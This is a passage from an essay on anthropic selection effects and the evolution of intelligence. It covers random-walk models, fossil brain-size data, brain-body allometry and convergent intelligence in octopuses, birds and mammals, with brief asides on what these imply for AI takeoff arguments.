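| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 2.1% | 36% | step 9 |
| 20 steps | 11.5% | 6.8% | step 15 |
| 100 steps | 48% | 1.6% | step 35 |
| 1,000 steps | 82% | 0.9% | step 73 |

With a deadline of 1,000 steps, only about 1 percent of the successful walks go straight up. Half take 73 steps or more, and the average is about 160. If we select only for arrival, we should therefore expect a slow, wandering climb when there is plenty of time, and a fast one only when there is very little.

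Hominins seem to have had plenty of time. If the seven steps correspond to the last 2.5 million years, each step took about 360,000 years, and 1,000 steps would take about 360 million. Earth is estimated to stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so the distant deadline is the better model. If the climb was lucky, most observers should therefore find a much longer history of brain growth than ours.

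This result is less secure than it looks, because several changes to the model make lucky climbs faster. One is to add catastrophes that undo evolutionary progress, which Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall study in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. If each step of the random walk carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that sends the lineage back to the start, the lineage must succeed between catastrophes, which in effect gives it a much nearer deadline. The final, successful climb then takes 22 steps on average instead of 160.

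The length of the climb also depends on when we start measuring. If we measure from the last time the walk was at its starting level, a successful climb takes only 17 steps on average, and 11 percent go straight up. Measuring hominin brain growth from 2.5 million years ago is similar, because that is about the last time brains were still close to their original size. But a 17-step climb still includes five steps down and twelve up. Gingerich's reconstruction has standstills but no long declines, though the fossils may be too sparse to reveal short ones.

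Being first could matter too. If 1,000 separate lineages start together, about eight will rise at every step by chance. If the first to reach the human level prevents the others from succeeding, observers will always see a fast climb in their own past. But this version also predicts that about 55 other lineages would be only two levels behind at that point, with brains equivalent to about 1,070 ml. There is no sign of so many near misses outside the hominins.

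### When selection pushes the other way

In the random walk, nothing pushes brain size in either direction. But large brains use a lot of energy, and selection probably works against them in many lineages. The few lineages that evolve large brains despite this selection do so quickly.

*First-Passage Duality* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2018) proved this for a particle that moves at random in a steady current. If the current carries the particle toward a target, it always arrives, and the average time is the distance divided by the speed of the current. If the current carries it away, it may never arrive, but when it does, the average time is exactly the same. Particles that take too long get swept away, so only the fast ones reach the target.

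In the seven-level walk without a deadline, the results are:

| Chance that a step goes up | Chance of ever arriving | Average time, if it arrives | Share of arrivals in seven steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in 4 | 100% | 14 steps | 13% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% | infinite | 0.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,187 | 14 steps | 13% |

The successful walks in the top and bottom rows take equally long because every successful path has seven more steps up than down. Swapping the chances of going up and down divides the probability of every successful path, fast or slow, by 3^7, or 2,187, so the mix of arrival times doesn't change. In the middle row, the average is infinite because a small share of walks wander for an extremely long time.

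The same symmetry appears in genetics. The geneticist Takeo Maruyama showed in 1974 that a harmful mutation that has reached a given frequency in a population is, on average, younger than a neutral one at that frequency and exactly as young as an equally strong beneficial one. *Deleterious Alleles in the Human Genome Are on Average Younger* (Kiezun, Pulit and colleagues, 2013) reports that in the complete genomes of 47 Dutch families of two parents and a child, rare variants likely to damage proteins tended to be younger than harmless ones at the same frequency. The symmetry between harmful and beneficial mutations is exact only under simplifying assumptions, such as a population of constant size.

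The speed of a successful climb in intelligence can't show that selection favoured it, because a lineage that climbed against selection would leave the same pattern of rises and falls as one that climbed with it. A lucky climb therefore remains logically possible, but such luck is so rare that lineages in which selection favours intelligence will usually produce most of the observers.

### The favoured lineage

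Suppose that selection pushes one lineage in 1,000 upward, giving it a 3 in 4 chance of rising at each step. It pushes the other 999 downward just as strongly, giving them a 1 in 4 chance. Each lineage has its own planet, so none can shut out another. For every 1,000 lineages, the favoured one always succeeds, while the others produce an average of 999/2,187, or about 0.46, successes between them. About 69 percent of successful lineages are therefore favoured ones.

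If the climb has 14 levels instead of seven, an unfavoured lineage's chance of success falls to 1 in 4.8 million, and 99.98 percent of successful lineages are favoured ones. The longer climb seems more realistic because the human brain probably required many separate improvements. Nearly all observers would then find that selection had strongly favoured greater intelligence in their ancestors, even though such selection occurs in only one lineage in 1,000.

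If selection instead pushed every lineage toward greater intelligence just as hard, the favoured lineage would climb exactly as fast. Observers who knew only the history of their own ancestors could not tell which of the two worlds they lived in. The two worlds differ only in the other 999 lineages, so the evidence has to come from those. The human lineage is a biased sample, because observers like us can only arise in a lineage that became intelligent.

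The speed does count against a third kind of world, in which most lineages wander without any push. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the 999 ordinary lineages would produce about 824 arrivals for every arrival from the favoured one, and most of those 824 would be slow, so a fast climb would be surprising. The speed of human evolution is therefore some evidence that a push was involved, but not that such a push is common.

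Someone can accept SIA, and conclude that civilizations are common, while still believing that selection for greater intelligence is rare. SIA favours worlds with many observers, but the number of observers depends on how many planets produce a civilization rather than on how many lineages on each planet are heading toward one. Suppose a planet has 10,000 independent lineages, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one where selection favours greater intelligence. The chance that the planet has at least one such lineage is 99.995 percent. If these lineages always produce a civilization, and the first to do so prevents the others from producing one, the planet will have about as many observers as one where selection favours greater intelligence in every lineage.

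The anthropic explanation fits the view that special conditions produced human intelligence. These may have been free hands, rich food or competition between clever rivals, but whichever they were, a lineage that had them would be much more likely to produce beings who study their past. The selection effect explains why we find those conditions in our past without implying that they are common.

However, selection for arrival predicts only that our ancestors had a push strong enough to get them to human-level intelligence, not that it was as strong as possible. If weaker pushes are much more common and there is plenty of time, most observers should come from lineages whose intelligence rose more slowly. The favoured-lineage explanation therefore works best if the conditions tend to reinforce one another, so that a lineage gets either a strong push or hardly any. Models in which human-sized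 brains evolve only under a narrow range of conditions offer some support for this, but nobody has measured how strong the push usually is.

### The late accident

The late accident puts nearly all of the luck into one event. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how this might work. In its scenario, intelligence needs two components, one that natural selection can easily improve and one so complex that evolution has almost no chance of finding it. Before the accident, our ancestors had only a crude substitute for the hard component, and it worked only for a narrow range of problems. Then the real one appeared by "sheer anthropic luck". Many improvements to the easy component suddenly became worthwhile, and natural selection made them within a few million years.

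This accounts for the speed without a long run of luck. It is also hard to refute with fossils, since brains could have grown gradually after the accident as selection adjusted the rest of the system. But it needs an explanation of why the hard component had to appear all at once.

In a comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah mentions but sets aside a simple version of the anthropic explanation, in which human culture required 50 changes that were useless separately and happened to occur together. Given Yudkowsky's estimate of how often a particular change to one letter of DNA appears, the chance of 50 specific changes in the same newborn is about 1 in 10^400, so a universe would have to be unimaginably large to be likely to contain even one such birth.

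In a large enough universe, some observers will owe their existence to 50 simultaneous mutations. Selection effects therefore make such an event believable, but it is still a poor explanation if the same ability can also evolve in small steps, because far more observers will have got it that way. Defenders of the late accident have to show that no gradual route existed, and a large gap between humans and chimpanzees doesn't show that.

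Language is an obvious candidate for the accident, since some theorists attribute it to a single mutation. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* argues that calculations of how mutations spread give no reason to prefer that view. A large benefit makes a mutation more likely to spread once it appears, but we can't infer from the benefit how likely the mutation was to appear.

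Another difficulty is when the accident happened. One commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* points out that chimpanzees seem to have self-awareness, some grasp of what others are thinking and an ability to solve problems, and suggests that the hard step came before them. If so, chimpanzees would have inherited its result too, and it couldn't by itself explain why only hominins changed so much. To explain that, the accident must have happened after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, which makes its timing testable. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) discusses several transitions that may have been extremely improbable, including the origin of life and intelligence itself. The spacing of such steps limits how many could plausibly have occurred in the last few million years.

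The choice between SSA and SIA matters most here. Under SSA, a late accident can be arbitrarily improbable, as long as the universe is large enough for it to happen somewhere. Under SIA, an accident that happens on one planet in 10^1000 is almost impossible to believe, because any easier way for intelligence to evolve would produce vastly more observers.

### What the favoured lineage concedes

The favoured lineage is the most plausible of the three explanations, but it also supports much of the chimp-to-human argument. That argument depends only on large gains being within reach of an ape-like brain, not on selection favouring intelligence in most species. Someone who thinks hominins were under unusually strong selection can accept that such gains were within reach, because on their view ordinary selection was enough to get from an ape's brain to ours.

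Evolution rarely selects strongly for intelligence, but that may also matter little for AI, because developers select for it on purpose. An AI project is therefore much more like the favoured lineage than the average animal. The late accident would be a much bigger obstacle to the argument, since engineers can't count on repeating an event that happens on one planet in 10^1000.

However, anthropic selection could also have favoured lineages whose brains were unusually easy to improve. Suppose ten lineages are under equally strong natural selection for intelligence. In nine, the basic design of the brain stops improving at about the level of a chimpanzee, but in the tenth it keeps improving. All the observers descend from the tenth, so they find that brains kept improving all the way from apes to themselves. Shulman raises the related possibility that the nervous system humans share with crows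 and octopuses happened to be easy to extend. If so, even those animals would be biased evidence of how readily evolution produces intelligence.

Yudkowsky's evidence that returns did not diminish sharply therefore comes from a lineage in which they could not have done so. It still shows that at least one design can be improved that far, which supports the case that human-level AI is possible. It is weaker evidence that other designs can be improved as easily, and an AI's design may be very different.

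The selection effect also applies only up to the level of intelligence that observers need. Our existence requires that our ancestors' brains could be improved to about our own level, but not that they could be improved any further, and a takeoff depends on what happens above that level.

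## Whether brains grow over time across lineages

If selection pushed most lineages toward greater intelligence, brains should have grown in many groups of animals, not only in ours. Researchers can check this with fossil skulls, and mammals have left the best record. Most researchers have studied mammals' brain size relative to body size, which is only a rough guide to intelligence.

### How to recognise a driven trend

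The simplest test for a driven trend is whether the minimum has risen, and the minimum absolute brain size of mammals has not. The earliest mammals were small-brained, shrew-like animals that lived more than 200 million years ago. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that mammal brains today range from less than 0.1 g in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to more than 9 kg in some whales. The answer is less obvious for relative brain size. The test can also mislead, because the minimum rises if small-brained species die out, even if brain size has not changed within any lineage.

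A more powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants. If 20 descendants each had an even chance of having a larger brain than their ancestor, 16 or more would have larger brains only about 0.6 percent of the time. The choice of ancestors matters, because descendants of an animal near the lower limit of brain size can hardly evolve smaller brains. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* cites the biologist Daniel McShea's advice to count only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above average. Palaeontologists can rarely identify true ancestors, so they usually reconstruct them from related species.

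The third test looks at subgroups well away from the lower limit. If most mammals have small brains and a few have very large ones, the distribution has a long upper tail, which a passive trend can produce. But under a passive trend, species within a large-brained subgroup such as the apes should spread out about equally in both directions. If the subgroup has a long upper tail of its own, a push towards larger brains is more likely. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* applies this test to backbones by calculating how much of the overall lopsidedness arises within subgroups and how much between them.

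The answer can depend on how broad a group is examined. For example, selection might enlarge brains in primates and shrink them in bats. Each group would then have a driven trend, while mammals as a whole would only become more varied in brain size.

### Jerison's fossil brains

Harry Jerison, who devised the EQ, measured living and fossil brains for decades. According to *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007), Drake and Sagan relied mainly on his work when they described a trend toward intelligence in the fossil record. The fullest version of the data appeared after Jerison's death, in *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025). It presents scans of 172 specimens, most of them endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the braincase. The next table groups their EQs by age and leaves out primates, so our own order can't be responsible for any rise.

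| Age (million years) | Specimens with an EQ | Lowest EQ | Median EQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–50 | 14 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 49–34 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 33–23 | 22 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 22–5 | 31 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Under 4, fossil | 15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Living | 21 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The median and minimum both more than triple, which looks like a driven trend. But the collection's living animals include no opossums or shrews, and adding them might well lower the last minimum. That minimum also depends on the method. It comes from a cast of a koala's brain, whereas fossils preserve only the braincase, and a cast of a koala's braincase gives an EQ of 0.66.

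Jerison's coauthors acknowledge other problems. The analysis treats related species as independent, although several horses that inherited large brains from one ancestor represent a single case of growth. After Jerison died, his coauthors also could not trace the source of every body mass. One South American fossil has an EQ of 1.74 because the table lists its weight as under 7 kg, while a relative with a slightly smaller brain weighs 80 kg.

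The neocortex provides a check that doesn't depend on body mass. Its share of the brain's surface, excluding the regions for smell, rose from an average of 15 to 20 percent about 60 million years ago to 50 to 58 percent today. These are ranges because the paper gives different figures in different places. The average mammal brain in the collection probably did change in the direction Jerison thought, but the average would rise under either a driven or a passive trend.

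### Lineweaver's critique

Charles Lineweaver, an astrophysicist at the Australian National University, argued against inferring a general trend from Jerison's earlier charts. He uses the name "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis" for the idea that animals tend to get smarter until they build radio telescopes. The name comes from the film in which other apes take over our role after civilization collapses.

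His main objection, which also applies to Russell's curve, is that we picked EQ because ours is the highest. A chart of nose length in the elephant's ancestors would look similar. A chart of the brain regions for smell in our own ancestors would suggest that evolution tends to shrink them, because ours are unusually small.

Lineweaver also objects to how Jerison drew the lines. Some stand for one species and others for thousands, so brain growth in dolphins looks as important as no change in a huge group. Most lines are flat after they branch off from the one leading to humans, except the three for birds, dolphins, and hoofed mammals together with carnivores. When he removed those three, all the remaining growth was on the human line.

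Lineweaver doesn't accept those exceptions as independent evidence either. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans, which lived about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and the genes that adjust brain growth. He compares these genes to a set of switches. Two lineages that inherit the same switches will sometimes end up with the same ones flipped, which needn't be a sign of universal pressure towards bigger brains.

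Finally, he argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved separately on isolated continents. It didn't, and Jerison's collection doesn't suggest that it was developing there. South America was an island continent for most of the last 60 million years. Its native hoofed mammals had EQs of 0.51 and 0.86 about 25 million years ago, 0.31 to 0.38 about 16 million years ago, and 0.29 in the 80 kg animal from six million years ago. In Australia, an extinct giant kangaroo scored 0.26 and a living one scores 0.34.

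### How good are the objections?

The objection that we chose to look at our own best trait is sound, so the human lineage can't be used as evidence of a general trend. The objection barely applies to other lineages, such as dolphins and carnivores, because our existence didn't depend on them.

The flat lines are also weaker evidence than the rising ones, because each summarises a whole group and Lineweaver acknowledges that the chart leaves out variation within groups. He proposed plotting every species separately. He expected a few rises, a few falls and very little change in most species, but he didn't carry out the test.

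The argument about shared genes works better for aliens than for animals on Earth. An alien lineage wouldn't have our genetic switches, so dolphins are poor evidence of how it would evolve. But on Earth, shared switches explain only why similar changes were possible. If changes to these switches enlarge brains much more often than they shrink them, we still need to explain why.

The absence of human-like intelligence on isolated landmasses is strong evidence only against the view that it evolves very easily. South America, Australia and Madagascar together have about 17 percent of the world's land. If the chance of producing a human-level species is proportional to area, and the whole Earth would produce one on average during the time these places were isolated, then the three together would produce 0.17 on average. The chance of finding none there would be 84 percent. If the whole Earth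 would produce 20 on average, that chance would be only about 3 percent.

### Brains after the dinosaurs

The start date matters a lot in the EQ table because the first row falls soon after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) CT-scanned newly found skulls to fill a gap in the data just after the impact. According to SABC News, their sample included 28 specimens from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and 96 from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago).

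Fossils indicate that mammals' relative brain size fell after the end-Cretaceous extinction. Mammals moved into roles that the dinosaurs had left empty, and their bodies grew faster than their brains. A chart that begins 60 million years ago therefore starts at a low point, and some of the later rise is a recovery.

Drake argued that mass extinctions speed up the growth of intelligence because cleverer animals are better able to survive them. The Paleocene fossils are a direct counterexample. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) suggests that large brains would probably have been a handicap in the chaos after the impact because they use a lot of energy.

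In the Eocene, relative brain size rose independently in several groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores, and both main orders of hoofed mammals. The neocortex grew most noticeably. Bertrand and colleagues attribute the increases to competition, which intensified as ecosystems filled up. Predators evolved relatively larger brains than plant-eaters, which fits that explanation, but skulls aren't direct evidence of what caused the growth.

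This is the best fossil evidence for something like a general evolutionary pressure toward larger brains. About five groups evolved larger brains during the same period, and four of them weren't our ancestors. But the pressure seems to have depended on circumstances, since it was absent or reversed during the preceding ten million years.

### Thirty lines or one curve

Whether a brain is large for its body depends on what size we expect it to be. In Jerison's EQ, expected brain mass is proportional to body mass raised to the two-thirds power, which gives a straight line with a slope of two-thirds on a chart with logarithmic scales.

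Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, tested that assumption on 107 extinct and 1,311 living species. They concluded that mammals follow 30 different lines relating brain size to body size. The original mammalian slope was 0.51, which means that a species twice as heavy as another has a brain about 42 percent larger. Among great apes the slope is 0.23, and the same difference in weight goes with a brain only 17 percent larger. Among hominins the slope is 1.10, and the heavier species has a brain more than twice as large.

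Species have evolved large brains relative to their bodies in several ways. Elephants evolved enormous bodies, but their brains grew even more than this required. Dolphins' brains grew while their bodies shrank. The California sea lion, however, is intelligent but has a small brain for its size. *New study has scientists re-evaluating relative brain size and mammalian intelligence* (2021) attributes this to selection for a bigger body in the water rather than for a smaller brain.

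Relative brain size also fell in many lineages. Smaers and colleagues found that brains shrank more than bodies did in bats, marsupials, many rodents, and the group that includes shrews, moles and hedgehogs. Rodents and bats together make up more than half of all mammal species.

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, offer a simpler account. They fitted 1,504 brain and body masses with a single curve:

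$$\log(\text{brain}) = a + b\log(\text{body}) + c\,(\log(\text{body}))^2$$

Here *c* is about −0.019, and because it is negative, the curve flattens as bodies get heavier. Extra body mass adds about 44 percent less brain in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This one curve fitted much better than a separate straight line for each order, and Venditti and colleagues found no significant differences in curvature between orders.

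The curve probably explains some of the shifts that Smaers and colleagues reported. They found steep slopes in several groups of small animals, such as bats, and shallow ones in groups of large animals, such as great apes and seals, as a single curve would predict. The curve doesn't explain the steep slope in hominins, which are large. Smaers and colleagues also found that hominin brains grew while bodies shrank, as in dolphins. Hawks, in *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, points out that this finding depends on average values for a handful of hominin species, and doubts that it would hold with more species and individuals.

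The curve also affects fossil EQs, because a straight line overestimates the expected brain size of very large animals. Some of the Paleocene drop could therefore be an artefact of increasing body size. Comparing animals of similar weight avoids this problem. In Jerison's data, *Arctocyon*, a mammal that lived 58 million years ago, weighed 16 kg and had a 7 ml brain, while a living 15 kg coyote has a 73 ml brain. *Coryphodon*, from 52 million years ago, weighed 394 kg and had a 91 ml brain, compared with 669 ml in a 400 kg Arabian horse. These pairs are extreme, but the differences are far too large for the curve to explain.

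### Which mammals have a trend

Venditti and colleagues then tested for a trend in each order. They estimated how fast relative brain size had evolved along every branch of the mammal family tree and added up the change from the root to each living species, counting increases and decreases alike. If increases and decreases were equally common, species with a lot of change would be as likely to have small brains as large ones. If those species mostly have large brains, most of the change was upward.

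Across all mammals, more change went with larger relative brains. Within individual orders, however, the trend was significant only in primates, carnivores and rodents. It was strongest in primates, slightly weaker in carnivores, and about half as strong in rodents. It disappeared when all the other mammals were pooled.

They also counted the branches on which brains grew, which is close to the ancestor-descendant test. Brains grew on more than 80 percent of primate branches, while bodies grew on fewer than 65 percent, so bigger bodies can't account for all of the brain growth. Carnivores were the only other order in which brains grew clearly more often than body growth would predict.

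This is fairly strong evidence against a general trend in mammals and for a driven trend in primates. The result covers only three orders, but one of them, rodents, accounts for about 40 percent of mammal species. The rodent result is the least secure of the three, because Smaers and colleagues found that relative brain size fell early in the history of many rodents. Both findings could be right if relative brain size fell at first and rose later, but the two teams also used different baselines.

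The method's main weakness is that it infers ancestral brain sizes from a statistical model. These reconstructions are most likely to go wrong when a trend exists, because the living descendants have all moved away from the ancestral size. Direct fossil evidence is patchy even for well-studied groups. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* supports a rise in the EQ of early whales, but notes that most earlier accounts of it used only five or six specimens.

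### Growth by extinction

Average brain size across species can also increase without brains growing in any lineage, if small-brained species are more likely to die out. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* reports that this happened to mammals at the end of the last Ice Age. Surviving species have larger brains than extinct relatives of similar body size, but their brains had not been evolving any faster.

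In Jerison's data, median encephalisation quotient (EQ) rises from 0.49 in the most recent fossils to 0.85 in living mammals, much too quickly for ordinary evolution. The rise probably reflects extinction, since many of those fossils are ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats, which had low EQs and left no descendants. Someone reconstructing brain evolution from the survivors alone could mistake such extinctions for brain growth.

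*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) disputes the use of Jerison's data as evidence that evolution favours intelligence. It cites a 2016 finding that larger-brained mammals are in greater danger of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, and points out that the lineages that have lasted longest never evolved general intelligence.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a bigger brain may help an animal cope with a new threat while slow breeding makes it harder for the population to recover. Which effect is larger probably depends on the threat. A trait can also spread within a species and still shorten the time that species lasts. The persistence of bacteria therefore doesn't show that selection disfavours intelligence in animals that already have brains.

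### Growth within hominins

Hominins are the extreme case of the primate trend. Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as it typically does in mammals. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) places the largest jump in primate intelligence after our ancestors split from the gorilla lineage. But it estimates the intelligence of extinct species from brain volume, so it isn't independent evidence that intelligence rose with brain size.

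*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compares four models of hominin brain size: a random walk, a steady upward trend, accelerating change with no preferred direction, and accelerating change with an upward trend. The last fitted best. By the usual conversion of the fit scores, the random walk had about one-eightieth as much support as the best model, the steady trend about one-eighteenth, and acceleration without a trend about half. The evidence that change in brain size accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had a direction.

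Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew within species, which is better evidence of direction because random change should have increased brain size in some species and reduced it in others. The increase was fastest in Neanderthals. After they accounted for body mass, the age of a species had no separate effect on brain size. They infer that each species inherited its predecessor's gains and added its own, and suggest that brains and culture or social life may have driven each other's growth.

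Hominin brains grew slowly compared with how fast selection can change a trait. Gingerich combined 14 earlier studies and estimated that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as biologists measure for traits in wild populations today. If steps of that size had gone up and down at random for 100,000 generations, or about 2.5 million years, brain size would typically have moved by 47 standard deviations (0.15 × √100,000). It actually grew from about 450 to 1,499 ml, which is only about 12 standard deviations, assuming that individuals varied by 10 percent. Most of the steps must have cancelled out, so something probably held brain size in place much of the time. This fits the two long standstills that Gingerich found.

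The small-brained *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* are the clearest exceptions to the trend. Both lived within the last few hundred thousand years, yet the brain of *H. floresiensis* was slightly smaller than the average for *Australopithecus afarensis* more than three million years ago. The largest hominin brains more than tripled in size over that time. Because the smallest stayed about the same size, hominins as a group fail the test of the minimum, although brains grew in most of the well-sampled lineages.

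How much the exceptions matter depends on their ancestry, which is uncertain. If *H. floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus* in Java, its brain shrank by more than half. If its ancestor was more like *Homo habilis*, the reduction was about 30 percent, and if it came from an australopith, there may have been hardly any change. In the first two cases, selection evidently reversed direction, perhaps because food was scarce on a small island. In the last, a hominin lineage survived for millions of years with hardly any brain growth, even though it had free hands and shared a recent ancestor with us.

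### What one rising lineage implies

A long increase in brain size in one lineage shows that larger brains were possible there and, if the increase was steady enough, that selection probably favoured them. It doesn't show how often selection favours larger brains elsewhere, especially when the lineage is our own.

The trends in carnivores and rodents are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that selection for larger brains is a one-in-a-thousand accident confined to our ancestors. But most mammalian orders have no detectable trend, and several groups trended toward smaller brains, so it is also unlikely that selection favours larger brains in most lineages.

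Venditti and colleagues estimate that primate brains had been growing relative to bodies for about 50 million years before hominins appeared. The six million years since our split from chimpanzees therefore cover only the last stretch, in a lineage with an exceptional start, and are a poor guide to how long a typical mammal lineage would take to reach human-level intelligence.

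## What independently evolved animal intelligence shows

Skulls show how big an animal's brain was but not what the animal could do with it, so researchers also study the behaviour of living animals. Several of the cleverest belong to lineages that separated from ours long before primates evolved. Our existence doesn't depend on these animals, so the selection effect distorts evidence from them much less than evidence from our own ancestors.

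### The sonar example

Under SSA, finding echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins, on Earth is evidence that it is common (present on 100 percent of planets with observers) rather than rare (present on 1 percent). Shulman and Bostrom get the size of the update from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds you started with by the ratio of the chances of finding it on each hypothesis. For someone who starts out evenly divided, the result is:

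$$\frac{P(\text{common} \mid \text{found})}{P(\text{rare} \mid \text{found})} = \frac{P(\text{common})}{P(\text{rare})} \times \frac{P(\text{found} \mid \text{common})}{P(\text{found} \mid \text{rare})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{1}{0.01} = 100$$

The probability that echolocation is common rises from 50 to 99 percent, but this result depends on the starting odds. Someone who began by thinking echolocation was 1,000 times as likely to be rare as common would still think it 10 times as likely to be rare.

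The next table extends the example to five hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 20 percent. It compares a trait like sonar with one that observers must have, such as a nervous system.

| Share of suitable planets with the trait | Probability before | After finding it, if observers don't need it | After finding it, if they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% | 20% |
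| 1% | 20% | 0.9% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.09% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 0.009% | 20% |

The last column doesn't change because every observer finds the necessary trait, whichever hypothesis is true.

Real cases fit this reasoning less well, because nobody chose to study sonar before seeing which traits had evolved. If 100 remarkable traits each occur independently on 1 percent of planets, about 63 percent of planets have at least one of them. Naturalists who noticed whichever trait their planet happened to have, and then applied the formula, would wrongly conclude that the trait was common. This objection applies less to intelligence, because anyone who wonders how hard our own intelligence was to evolve has a reason to look for it in other animals, whatever else lives on the planet.

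### The clever animals

A case of convergence is evidence only about the period after that animal's ancestors separated from ours, because both lineages inherited whatever their common ancestor already had. The cases therefore cover very different amounts of history.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Reported abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | solving puzzles, opening jars, carrying shells as shields |
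| Crows and parrots | about 320 million years ago | making tools, planning, counting |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | using tools, judging quantities, recognising themselves in mirrors |
| Whales and dolphins | about 85 million years ago | complex communication, recognising themselves in mirrors |

Octopuses are the example that has evolved separately from us for the longest time. Shulman and Bostrom describe our common ancestor with them, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the parts of their brains that handle thinking look nothing like ours, except that they are also made of neurons.

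In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2025) argue that arthropods (the group that includes insects), vertebrates, and octopuses with their relatives all evolved complex brains independently. The philosopher Rachell Powell, in a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, calls bees the most astounding example. Although a honeybee has just under a million neurons, Powell says there is compelling evidence that bees can learn the ideas of "same" and "different" from shapes and then apply them to smells.

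In the best-known bird experiment, researchers put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube. A New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out, without being trained to do so. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they pass on particular ways of using them. They also deceive other crows about where they have hidden food. Alex, an African grey parrot, could count and identify objects, and wild cockatoos open rubbish bins that people have tried to secure against them. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

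Elephants use tools, have a sense of number and seem to show empathy. Some also pass the mirror test, in which a researcher marks a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror and watches whether it investigates the mark. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that describes elephants as comparable to non-human apes. In 2001, Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported that two captive bottlenose dolphins passed a version of the test, using their reflections to inspect marked parts of their bodies. In *Beautiful Minds*, Marino (2008) attributes the similarity between dolphins and primates to the demands of social life, because the two groups live in such different physical surroundings.

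Shulman and Bostrom argue that convergent evolution in these animals makes it much less likely that learning, memory or tool use was the great obstacle to human-level intelligence. Our overall belief that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our beliefs in each way it could be hard, so ruling some of them out should lower it. Elephants and dolphins are weaker evidence here than octopuses, because their ancestors already had a mammal's brain, including a neocortex.

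### Did birds and mammals build their brains separately?

According to *View-invariant representations in ancestral cortex*, the animals that gave rise to both reptiles and mammals first appeared about 320 million years ago. Birds descend from reptiles. If the brain circuits that birds and mammals use for complex thought go back to those early animals, the two groups are not fully independent examples of intelligence evolving, because both inherited part of it from a common ancestor.

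Neuroanatomists used to think that birds acted mostly on reflex, because bird brains have clumps of neurons instead of the six orderly layers of a mammal's neocortex. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten mapped the wiring of pigeons' brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and came to the opposite conclusion, because the neocortex and the ridge develop from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. The disagreement lasted for decades because Karten's followers kept studying adult wiring while Puelles's kept studying embryos.

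Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 used newer methods that can follow a cell from the embryo to the adult brain. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. They traced when and where each type of neuron formed, and used RNA sequencing to identify its active genes. Birds and mammals ended up with similar circuits, but built them at different times in development, in different regions and with different sets of genes. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) interprets this as convergent evolution.

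In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues catalogued the cells of the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. The animals shared most types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had mostly diverged, though not in the hippocampus, which handles memory. Surprisingly, neurons in part of the bird pallium resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex, and Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025) says the two probably have a common origin.

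The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare enhancers, stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in a cell. Inhibitory neurons had very similar enhancer patterns in birds and mammals. Quanta Magazine reports that mice, chickens and humans also share some of the DNA that influences how the neocortex or the ridge develops.

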